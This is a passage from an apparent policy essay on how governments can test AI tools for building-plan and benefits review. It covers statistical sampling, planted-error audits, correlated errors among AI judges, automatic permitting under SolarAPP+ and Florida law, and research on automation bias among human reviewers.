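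But the sample contained only six misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.3%. That corresponds to roughly 900 to 4,100 missed violations and a recall between 42% and 77%. An honest report would include those ranges. To make them about half as wide, the experts would need to examine four times as many passes.

To decide whether 61% is good enough, the agency also needs to know how well people do without the tool. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They worked with Colorado's labor department on software that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims. Staff handled real past cases, some with the AI and some without, and the department's quality team scored the results.

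Work done with the AI was substantially better than the work in the department's historical files, and staff rated the tool highly. But staff who used it were no faster, and their work no better, than staff in the same trial who worked without it. Perhaps people take more care when they know they are in a trial. A department that had only its old files and a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the tool worked.

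### How many cases are enough

Even if the experts find no errors in the sample, the software may still make some. If it were wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly drawn cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So after 300 cases without an error, an agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%.

With no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) An agency needs 3,000 cases without an error to support a claim of "under 0.1%". A vendor who reports a trial of 30 projects without a mistake has shown only that the error rate is probably below 10%. One error in 300 cases raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and the agency would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further errors, to claim "under 1%".

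These figures apply to the whole mix of work in the sample, so they reveal little about rare kinds of check. If 2% of a city's checks concern fire escapes, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. All six could be correct even if the software got more than a third of fire escapes wrong. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers, and the exact upper limit on the error rate after six correct cases is 39%.) The city would need a random sample of 15,000 checks to get about 300 fire escapes.

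To solve this, the city can sample the dangerous types separately, for example 300 checks on fire escapes and 300 on everything else. It then has to weight the results by each group's share of the work to get an overall error rate. If the experts find 15 errors among the fire escapes and three among the rest, the error rates are 5% and 1%. The combined sample has 18 errors in 600, or 3%, but fire escapes are only 2% of the work, so the overall rate is about 1.1%. The city should also publish the 5% figure because it matters most for safety.

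Wisconsin similarly broke down its results for software that cleared holds on unemployment claims. According to Ho and colleagues, the state compared the software's predictions with its staff's decisions and calculated an error rate for each type of hold. They report rates from 5.5% to 26.8%, so officials would have learned very little from a single average.

### Planting known errors

Sampling can also measure how well reviewers check the AI's work. The usual method is to plant, or "seed," errors. A supervisor takes an AI report on a building with a known violation, deletes the entry for that violation, and puts the report among the reviewers' ordinary work. The supervisor keeps a list of the planted cases and removes them before anyone issues a permit.

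Suppose the supervisor plants 40 errors and the checkers catch 30, or 75%. In the same period they find 60 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then 60 is 75% of the total, so there were about 80 real errors and the checkers missed about 20.

The estimate is rough because only 40 errors were planted. The true catch rate could be from about 60% to 86%, so the total number of real errors could be from 70 to 100, with 10 to 40 still unfound. The calculation also works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the checkers catch only half of the real errors, there are 120 in total and 60 remain, three times the estimate. People tend to invent noticeable errors, so the method will more often overstate an office's catch rate than understate it.

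Airports have used this idea for more than twenty years. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the systems that manufacturers were preparing for American airports. These systems would store each officer's responses for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA worried about realism from the start, and *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) set out a test of whether the false images were as realistic as images of real threats.

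*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how well this works. They analysed about 1.2 million false threats that 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years. The software put a false threat into about 3% of bags. When an officer pressed the button for a suspected threat, the software showed at once whether the threat was false, and the officer then had to look at the real bag again. The researchers compared these results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

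Officers who caught more of the false images were also more likely to catch the real items. An officer one standard deviation above the average on the false images had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But officers caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so an officer who catches 90% of the false images will probably catch less than 90% of the real items. The researchers also cite earlier work in which officers thought about a third of the false images looked unrealistic.

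A permit office can therefore use planted errors to compare months or teams, but they probably underestimate the number of errors. Comparing individual reviewers is harder. The airport needed about 100 false images per officer for a rough ranking, and over 200 on average before the scores were reliable enough to justify consequences such as retraining. A plan reviewer given two planted errors a week would take about a year to reach 100. The office also needs a steady supply of new planted errors. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the officers had improved or just got used to the images.

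People are worse at noticing things they rarely encounter. If real omissions turn up once a month, a few planted ones may also keep reviewers attentive.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the version the agency tested. Vendors replace the underlying language model, cities adopt new editions of the building code, and a redesigned application form can move the box the software reads. Any of these can change the error rate without anyone noticing.

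In a comment to OMB, Stanford RegLab (2024) supported testing in real conditions and warned that governments tend to buy technology as a one-time event, which is poorly suited to such testing. Auditors in Wisconsin wanted ongoing tests of the software for unemployment claims, but the agency refused. It seems to have taken the request as a demand to retrain the model, which it considered necessary only after a significant change in law or policy.

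American rules for medical devices offer a more careful model. A manufacturer can submit a plan in advance for how it will change its software. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), under the regulator's guidance such a plan should justify the standard for judging results and keep the test data sequestered, meaning inaccessible to the product's developers. A city could do the same on a small scale by keeping a few hundred past cases with agreed answers, never showing them to the vendor, and running every new version on them before it goes live. When the building code changes, someone has to correct the answers before the next test, since a 44-inch stair that used to comply may no longer do so, or the reverse. The city also needs a fresh random sample now and then, because old cases gradually stop resembling the current work.

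The contract has to allow such testing. *The Law of Evaluation* describes a law school that nearly signed an AI product licence prohibiting the school from conducting any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Federal guidance on buying AI tells agencies to secure the right to monitor and evaluate performance, and to require a vendor to return to the previous version if a new one falls below standard.

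### A second AI model as the checker

Since expert time is scarce, an agency might use a second AI model to check the first. This works well if the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong in 8% of cases and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in fewer than one case in 150.

Different AI models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the scores of weaker models, because any errors they shared with that model were marked correct.

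Newer models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At that correlation, if two models are each wrong in 8% of cases, the second will also be wrong in about 60% of the first's errors.

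Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. The three leading models together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one model alone. Ten judges made from five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, were equivalent to about 3.5. The researchers got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with weaker ones, since the two groups share few errors, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate on this test than that of the three leading models. Adding a different kind of software may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with so-called decision models and found that their errors were also correlated and that combining them brought only small gains.

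None of these studies tested building plans or statutes, so the figures for those tasks could be better or worse. But even if a second model repeated 60% of the first model's errors, it would catch the other 40% at very little cost, which seems well worth having. An agency can sensibly use each disagreement between the models as a lead for a human reviewer. Agreement isn't proof, because the shared errors are all among the items where both models answered "no problem", so the experts' random sample has to include some of those items.

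Agencies can also use that sample to measure how much the second model helps. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers, and the cases that two experts have already worked through can serve as that set. People often skip this step. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, and in 13 of them no human expert validated the judges.

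### The single unsafe building

The obvious objection to testing on samples is that high average accuracy does not help the people affected by an error. Legal writers sometimes describe due process as requiring a "tolerable average level of accuracy", a phrase that *The Law of Evaluation* quotes with approval, but a family whose only stair is too narrow does not benefit if 99.9% of the city's stairs are fine. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine, where a trial can show that an AI system helps patients on average without establishing that every diagnosis during the trial was warranted.

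I think the objection is right about what a sample can do, but it proves less than it seems to.

If a city tests 3,000 of its 100,000 yearly checks and finds no errors, the result supports an error rate under 0.1%, which could still mean up to 100 missed violations a year. The test does not catch errors in the other 97,000 checks. But a 36-second look at each of them would not catch many either, and the city would have no idea how many violations it had missed.

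The legal argument also fits permits less well than benefits. Someone who loses a benefit knows it and can appeal. When software misses a violation, the applicant gets the permit and has nothing to appeal, and the people at risk are future occupants who took no part in the decision. Due process, as Ho and colleagues use it, mainly protects people from losing something to the government, so it offers those occupants little. However, the lack of complaints strengthens the practical case for testing.

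Agencies can test AI systems on samples and still have people review individual cases. Ho and colleagues want the most rigorous evaluation where software decides cases on its own and the stakes are highest. A city can use its test results to decide which checks still need full human review. If the software misses 5% of fire-escape violations, a qualified person should review every fire escape from scratch, whatever the software's overall error rate.

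A test can also help a city find particular buildings to recheck. Suppose the experts find that the software missed a narrow stair because it ignored a standpipe. The city can then search its approved plans for other stairs with standpipes and send someone to measure those stairs.

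## The view that software can decide clear-cut cases without prior human review

If tests can show a city which checks still need a full human review, they can also show which could go without one. Some people would let software decide those cases alone, with people inspecting the finished work and auditing a share of the permits afterwards. Many American cities and counties already do this for home solar panels. A contractor enters the system's details into SolarAPP+, a website that compares them with the codes and approves a compliant design at once. Nobody at the city has to look at the design before an inspector visits the house.

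### The case for automatic approval

Supporters complain most about delay. The campaign group Environment America points out in *More rooftop solar, less red tape* that even a straightforward rooftop system can wait months for approval. *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, by Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024), found that ordinary solar permits took a median of seven business days, and that about 13% took more than 30. With SolarAPP+, the median was zero, and fewer than 1% took more than 30 days. Cook and most of the other researchers worked at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), the US government laboratory that built SolarAPP+. The International Code Council's *NREL Releases Its 2022 SolarAPP+ Performance Review* repeats the laboratory's finding that faster permits caused no trouble at inspection.

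Another argument is that a fixed rule treats applicants equally. It gives two applicants with the same system the same answer, which human reviewers don't always do. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003) found that the city's buildings department had no formal guidelines for deciding which problems were serious. One borough's office might therefore treat a problem as serious when another did not.

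Automatic approval also frees experts for work that needs them. Cities told NREL that manually reviewing a solar permit takes 25 to 60 minutes. A reviewer could spend that time on a question of judgement like the hotel stair.

Supporters of SolarAPP+ want software to approve simple projects, not buildings such as hotels. It accepts only home rooftop systems that meet a list of conditions, and everything else goes through ordinary review. The software therefore has to decide whether a case is clear-cut before it decides whether the design complies, and a mistake in the first decision could send a hard case to automated review.

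### Deterministic checks and the numbers that feed them

A deterministic check is a fixed rule that always gives the same result for the same input. An example is the "120% rule", which according to NREL governs how most SolarAPP+ systems without batteries connect to the grid. Solar panels often feed power into the home's electrical panel, where a metal bar can safely carry only a limited current. In the rule's usual form, the ratings of the main breaker and the solar breaker together may not exceed 120% of the bar's rating. The limit for a 200-amp bar is therefore 240 amps, so a 50-amp solar breaker fails with a 200-amp main breaker (250 amps in total) but passes with a 175-amp one (225 amps).

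Anyone can redo that sum, and reviewers should all get the same answer. But the answer depends on the three numbers being accurate. In SolarAPP+, the contractor enters them. A plan-review tool might instead use AI to read them from a drawing, and a misreading can then produce a wrong result even when the rule is sound.

Suppose the bar and the main breaker are both rated at 100 amps, which leaves 20 amps for solar. If the AI misreads the bar's rating as 200, it will calculate a limit of 140 amps and pass a 40-amp solar breaker, which is twice the real limit. The report would show a correct calculation based on a wrong rating. Repeating the check with the same misread rating would give the same wrong answer, so consistent results aren't evidence of accuracy.

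Applicants asked to confirm the numbers that the AI extracted have little reason to correct a mistake in their favour. It would be safer for the city to have applicants type each number themselves, have the AI read it separately from the drawing, and send any mismatch to a person.

Even typed answers can be wrong in ways that a form can't detect. The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole* (2022) reports that New York's online filing system, DOB NOW, rejects applications with certain sections blank and offers only the options that fit the type of project. These deterministic checks are useful, but if the applicant chooses the wrong type of project, the form will offer the wrong options and check the wrong things. The New York City Department of Buildings' *December 2025 Enforcement Actions* (2025) describes an engineer who had filed applications for minor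 alterations when the plans changed the building's use, exits or occupancy.

Statute checks and document searches also contain a few clear-cut questions. Software can check whether a cited section number exists in the current code or whether an email was sent between two dates, but it has no fixed rule for deciding whether the section answers the question or whether an email saying "Fine, go ahead" is about the paving contract. Many building code requirements are also hard to express as clear logic, as Seattle found in its trial.

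### Florida's laws of 2025 and 2026

Florida has written part of this view into law. An owner can hire a "private provider" to review plans in place of the city. The provider must be a licensed engineer, architect or building code administrator, and may not review a building that their own firm designed or built.

HB 683, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to construction regulations* (2025), lets private providers use an "automated or software-based plans review system" for plans that involve only one construction trade. The act's examples include solar panels and batteries, reroofing without structural changes, wiring, water heaters, and fences more than six feet high. The wording is broad enough to cover both software that applies fixed rules and generative AI. The software must be "designed to determine compliance" with at least one code, but the act sets no test of its accuracy.

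The provider must still sign a sworn statement that the plans comply and "were reviewed by the affiant", the person taking the oath. The act doesn't explain how this fits with automated review. A provider who compares the software's results with the plans can plainly swear to having reviewed them. The oath is harder to justify if the provider only opens a summary marked "compliant", although it extends only to the provider's "knowledge and belief".

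The act also allows the information that the software reviewed to replace the plans normally included in an application to the city. If that information is a list of numbers taken from a drawing, a city official can repeat the arithmetic but can't tell whether the numbers match the drawing.

Under the 2025 act, the city's building official could still review the plans against the code and refuse the permit, if both were done in time. HB 803, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to building permits and inspections* (2026), removed most of that power on July 1, 2026.

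| | Under HB 683 (2025) | Since July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that software may review | Single-trade plans | Single-trade plans |
| What the official may check | Whether the plans comply with the building code | Whether the forms are complete |
| Usual deadline for a notice | 20 business days | 10 business days |
| Deadline for single-trade plans for a one- or two-family home | 5 business days | 5 business days |
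| If the official gives no notice in time | The permit counts as approved | The permit counts as approved |

The new limit applies to every set of plans that a private provider has found compliant, whether or not the provider used software. Officials may still check the plans against local ordinances, floodplain rules and site requirements, and for life-safety matters unrelated to the building code. The limit also excludes fire prevention codes. If the official reports an incomplete form, the review period pauses until the applicant resubmits. The official then has the remaining time plus five business days, and can raise only the points in the original notice.

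One subsection is hard to reconcile with the rest. If the provider is an engineer or architect and seals the affidavit, the official has ten business days to issue the permit or identify "specific plan features" that violate the code. The official can hardly identify such features without reviewing the plans, and the new limit forbids that review. Cities and providers may well argue about which provision prevails.

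Florida's later checks are weaker than they sound. The provider who reviewed the plans can also inspect the work, in person or virtually. City officials may visit the site to make sure the inspections are happening, and can stop work that immediately threatens safety. But once a provider has found the construction compliant, officials may inspect it themselves only if they know the provider skipped a required inspection.

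The statute also limits audits. It defines an audit as confirming that the provider did the work, for example that the affidavit is complete and the inspections are on record. Officials may not "replicate the plan review" unless the statute expressly authorises it. They must give five business days' notice, and can audit the same firm only four times a year unless a building poses an immediate threat. So a Florida city apparently can't have its own experts recheck a random sample of software-approved plans.

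In exchange, owners get some protection, since the provider must carry at least $1 million of liability insurance per occurrence and can be disciplined by a licensing board. The city is immune from liability for the provider's work. Florida has therefore kept a qualified person who answers for mistakes, but made it much harder for anyone else to find those mistakes.

### Results from SolarAPP+

SolarAPP+ has the longest record of automatic approval for building work. NREL (now NLR) launched it in July 2021. Contractors submitted 11,092 projects in 2022 and 18,906 in 2023, and NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026) counts 37,393 permits in 2024. Many of the cities and counties that joined in late 2023 did so because California had begun to require automatic permitting.

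Contractors also made 2,842 revisions to their projects in 2022 and 2,879 in 2023, or about 26 and 15 per 100 projects. These figures include changes made during inspection, and a revision can mean that the customer wanted different panels, so they don't measure the software's errors. The reviews compare inspection failures instead. For 2021, NREL reported the share of inspections that failed, while the later figures are the share of projects that failed at least one inspection.

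| Year of data | Cities and counties compared | SolarAPP+ failures | Ordinary permit failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 17% | 27% |
| 2022 | 12 | 17% | 24% |
| 2023, systems without batteries | 11 | 35% | 29% |
| 2023, the same without Phoenix | 10 | 23% | 26% |

The result reversed in 2023 because of Phoenix, which issued the most SolarAPP+ permits and was one of the few places where those projects failed more often than ordinary ones. In seven of the 11 places, SolarAPP+ projects failed no more often than the others. But an agency considering automatic permits can't exclude Phoenix, because its own results might be similar.

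The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the software. Contractors choose which route to use, and Cook and colleagues warn that those who prefer SolarAPP+ may be better or worse at getting through the process than other contractors. The ordinary group also includes systems that were ineligible for SolarAPP+. If these systems tend to be more complicated, they would make SolarAPP+ look better than it is. NREL called the idea that automatic permits reduce failures a "working hypothesis", which seems right. The weaker claim that automatic permits don't cause many more failures fits the data somewhat better.

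Most of the failures reveal little about the software's decisions. In 2023, 78% of those with a known reason involved poor workmanship, and about 13% involved scheduling, usually because nobody was home. In 17%, the installation didn't match the approved plan or the inspection checklist wasn't on site. Some failures had more than one reason. None of these categories counts designs that the software should have rejected, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often it approved one.

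SolarAPP+ applies fixed rules to numbers that contractors type in and never has to find features such as standpipes on a drawing, so it is also not a test of generative AI.

### New York's audits of self-certified plans

Since 1995, New York City has approved building plans first and checked them later, relying on professionals rather than software. An architect or engineer can certify that the plans in an application comply, and the department then accepts them without a full examination. Under the New York City Administrative Code's *Less than full examination of applications for construction and related document approval*, that acceptance has the same legal force as approval after a full examination. Professionals certified 104,939 jobs this way in fiscal year 2025, according to the New York City Department of Buildings. The program is evidence of how well audits work as the main safeguard,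 though not of how accurate any AI is.

The early results were poor. In fiscal year 2001 the department's auditors found errors in 59% of the self-certified applications they examined. The comptroller's team then reviewed 73 applications and found errors in 67%. The department had already audited 25 of those 73, and in 14 of them the comptroller's team found problems that the department's auditors had missed.

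The department also often failed to do the audits. Its policy was to audit a random 20% of self-certified applications. For fiscal year 2010 its computer selected 10,094, but staff audited only 5,543, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’s Audit* (2011). Officials said auditors might skip some when the workload was too heavy. About a fifth of the audited applications had problems serious enough to prompt a notice that the city might revoke the permit. If the skipped applications were similar, roughly 900 of them had such problems.

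Larger projects in Brooklyn and Queens got even less attention. CityLand's *Audit faults Buildings on self certification program* reports that the offices there reviewed applications for new buildings and major alterations only for zoning before issuing permits, so nobody audited their exits or fire safety. Five years later, the department was still auditing little more than half of the required 20%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’ Controls* (2016) describes how the department then replaced that target with a "representative" sample before it had finished deciding which risks the sample should represent.

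The New York City Department of Buildings audited 23.3% of self-certified jobs after approval in fiscal year 2025, and 2.3% of the eligible audits failed. That rate is much lower than the older figures but isn't comparable with them, because they counted applications with any error (59%) or with a revocation notice (about 20%). The kind of audit has also changed. In fiscal year 2022 the department audited 1.6% of applications for compliance with the construction codes, down from 13.4% three years earlier, and explained that DOB NOW now caught many of the same problems. Its report for fiscal 2025 stated that zoning audits and special audits continued but that "program audits" would be on hold until new software was ready. The 2.3% may therefore include few general checks of things like exits.

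Those problems still exist. The New York City Department of Buildings' *June 2025 Enforcement Actions* (2025) describes an engineer whose self-certified plans showed an interior stair that wasn't enclosed at cellar level and a cellar without the two required exits. The engineer gave up the right to self-certify after the audits.

At a 2024 council hearing, the department discussed choosing which plans to audit based on risk, and an official confirmed that it would consider past violations and debts, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Risk based auditing and self certified plans* (2024). That should find more bad plans per audit, but the city would still need some random audits to estimate how common bad plans are overall.

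### What later checks can miss

People who oppose automatic approval doubt that an inspection can replace a plan review. An inspector mostly checks that the building matches the approved plans, and so can miss a fault in the plans themselves. An experienced inspector might still notice that a cellar has only one exit, but discovering that a beam is too weak requires a calculation, and a ceiling may hide the beam by the final visit. The problem can be worse when the same software also prepares the inspection. SolarAPP+ generates the inspector's checklist from the data it used to approve the design, so a requirement missing from its rules could also be missing from the checklist.

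Even when the inspector finds a fault, it may be expensive to fix. The cost is small for home solar, where Cook and colleagues assume that correcting a failed inspection takes eight hours of work and costs about $200. Fixing a stair that is five inches too narrow between concrete walls would cost far more, and as the Minneapolis demolition case showed, a city may not be able to take back a permit once the owner has relied on it. Most of the jobs on Florida's single-trade list, such as fences and water heaters, have repair costs closer to those of home solar. But a fault that is cheap to repair can still be dangerous, since bad wiring can start a fire before anyone fixes it.

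The objection that applies most directly to software is that one wrong rule repeats its error in every case it covers. A careless reviewer makes mistakes in one office, but a rule that was wrong for just 1% of the SolarAPP+ permits of 2024 would have left about 370 homes with the same fault. Rules do need correcting after launch. SolarAPP+'s *Software Releases* records that a February 2024 update added a check and a warning for homes with an electrical service of less than 100 amps, and clarified labels on the inspection checklist to avoid needless failures. Nothing in those notes suggests that earlier versions approved an unsafe system, but every earlier application went through without the added check.

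Repeated errors are at least easy to trace. Once somebody finds a wrong rule, the city can correct it for everyone and search its stored data for every permit that depended on it. It can't do that with a tired reviewer's scattered mistakes. New York City must sanction an architect or engineer who, within 12 months, submits two self-certified applications with errors that lead it to revoke the permits. As a similar precaution, a city could suspend automatic approval under any rule that turned out to be wrong twice.

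This advantage largely disappears when AI reads the drawings. If the software misread 100 amps as 200 on some plans, the stored data would show 200 both for those homes and for homes that really have 200, and the city would have to go back to every drawing to tell them apart. Automatic approval is therefore much easier to defend when a responsible person has typed the numbers than when only the AI has read them.

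## The view that human review often fails as a safeguard

A city worried about misread drawings could have someone check every number the AI extracted against the original sheet. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such safeguards often fail because people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes.

### Green's argument

Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others let staff overrule the algorithm or require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people noticing when the algorithm is wrong, but Green reads the research as showing that people can't do this reliably.

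A policy that assumes human reviewers will catch a tool's errors can do harm. Suppose a vendor offers a city a plan-review tool that misses too many violations to run unsupervised. The city can still buy it and tell residents that a qualified person makes every decision. The promise of review then makes a weak system look acceptable. If a missed violation later injures someone, the city and the vendor can blame the reviewer who approved the report, who may have had only a minute to read it. Green has since raised the lack of time again. People who oversee algorithms have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

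Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. A permit office, for example, might give reviewers the software's reports on old plans with known violations, publish the share of violations missed by the software that the reviewers caught, and put the purchase to a city council vote.

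The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some in public administration. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) anticipates compliance tests that range from simple checklists to experiments. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while testers recorded whether the overseers noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly. This would give much better evidence than a checklist, but it would require people who know how to run experiments.

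Green wrote before language models were common in government, and much of the research at the time was about simpler tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. So it matters why people miss a machine's mistakes, and whether trained staff using newer software miss them too.

### Automation bias, anchoring and fatigue

Research on automation bias began with aviation and similar work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias produces, following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A plan reviewer makes the first kind by accepting an AI report's "44 inches" for a stair that is 34 inches wide, and the second by never looking at a floor that the report doesn't mention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface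 and whether people have to answer for the result.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review in which clinicians gave up a correct judgement for a computer's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a 2017 analysis in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

Anchoring is a separate effect, in which a person's estimate shifts towards the first number they see. Researchers measure it with the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moved towards the advice divided by the gap between their initial estimate and the advice. Suppose a reviewer estimates that storage takes up 30% of a floor, sees the software's figure of 10%, and settles on 20%. The reviewer has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30%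 of the way, and a study in which family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way.

Moving halfway towards the advice is reasonable, because averaging is often the best way to combine two independent estimates. Anchoring on the advice therefore does harm mainly when the advice is bad. Anchoring also requires some room for judgement, and a reviewer has little when measuring a stair on the drawing.

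The evidence on fatigue is weaker. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the best-known example, a 2011 study of parole hearings in which the share of favourable rulings fell steadily through a session and recovered after the judges ate. Critics have disputed that fatigue explains the pattern, because the cases were not heard in random order. Few people would deny that reviewers get tired, but it is hard to say how many more errors they miss as a result.

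### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

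One explanation for these failures is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research on radiologists, in which more than a third of missed cancers were in places where the radiologist had never looked directly. Training doesn't remove the tendency to stop early. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

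Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of errors as an agency's software improves. If Wolfe's figures carried over to 1,000 AI results of which 500 were wrong, reviewers would catch 93% of the errors and miss 35. If only ten were wrong, they would catch 70% and miss three. Better software is still preferable because fewer errors get through in total. But an agency that tested its reviewers on a batch in which half the results were wrong would measure a catch rate of 93% and then get 70% in ordinary use.

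*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer. It also produced more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated that success with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Extra displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the session, helped the students find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. The students also searched slightly longer before giving up, an average of 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

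The gain was narrow. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the extra displays contained more often. If an office plants known errors among real results to keep reviewers alert, examples of stairs that are too narrow may therefore do little to help them notice a missing exit.

The percentages may not apply to plan review, because searching for a letter takes seconds and reviewing a set of plans can take hours. But the students had one advantage over a plan reviewer, because they knew exactly what they were looking for.

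### Caseworkers who saw a chatbot's answers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles an agency's legal work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp program. The researchers based the questions on errors that benefits offices make, and two experts confirmed each answer.

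A control group of 31 caseworkers answered unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
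| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The suggestions clearly helped on average, but the caseworkers were poor at telling the good ones from the bad. To measure the harm from a wrong suggestion, the researchers compared answers to 35 of the harder questions, which 38% of unaided caseworkers got right. A wrong suggestion cut that by 18 points. On the four easy questions among the 35, which about three-quarters of unaided caseworkers got right, it cut accuracy by about two-thirds. That last figure is rough because it rests on so few questions, but it is the most worrying one because these caseworkers knew the answer and gave it up.

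Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%. Caseworkers' guesses about their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between accurate chatbots and inaccurate ones.

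The experiment resembles a lawyer's statute check in that trained people applied real rules with awkward exceptions. But an agency lawyer can open the statute, while the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. They could only judge whether a suggestion sounded right, so the experiment shows what happens when people review AI answers without going to the source. The caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, almost exactly the time that the city with 10,000 results a month could give each result.

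### Experiments with pathologists, online workers and cadets

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall. But in 38 of the 560 pairs of estimates, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Another 29 changes were helpful. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 switches may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of estimating the same thing twice. Estimating tumour cells is somewhat like reading a drawing by eye, though no building code asks for that kind of estimate.

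Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested something closer to checking the numbers that software has extracted from a plan. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly found in the table. The workers had to decide whether the figure was right. The share of errors they caught depended heavily on the type:

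- 82% when the figure was garbled, for example with confused digits
- about 77% when the figure came from the wrong row or column
- 31% when spotting the error required applying the rules on what counts

If this pattern holds for plans, a reviewer who compares extracted numbers with the drawing will catch most misread digits but will more often overlook a correctly read "48" that should have excluded the standpipe. The catch rates could be lower in practice, because four of the seven suggestions the researchers scored were wrong, and no agency would buy a tool with that error rate. They could also be higher, because the participants were crowdworkers on a small fixed fee, while a plan reviewer knows the code.

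Researchers disagree about how much professional knowledge protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker where experts in the nine did tasks that matched their jobs.

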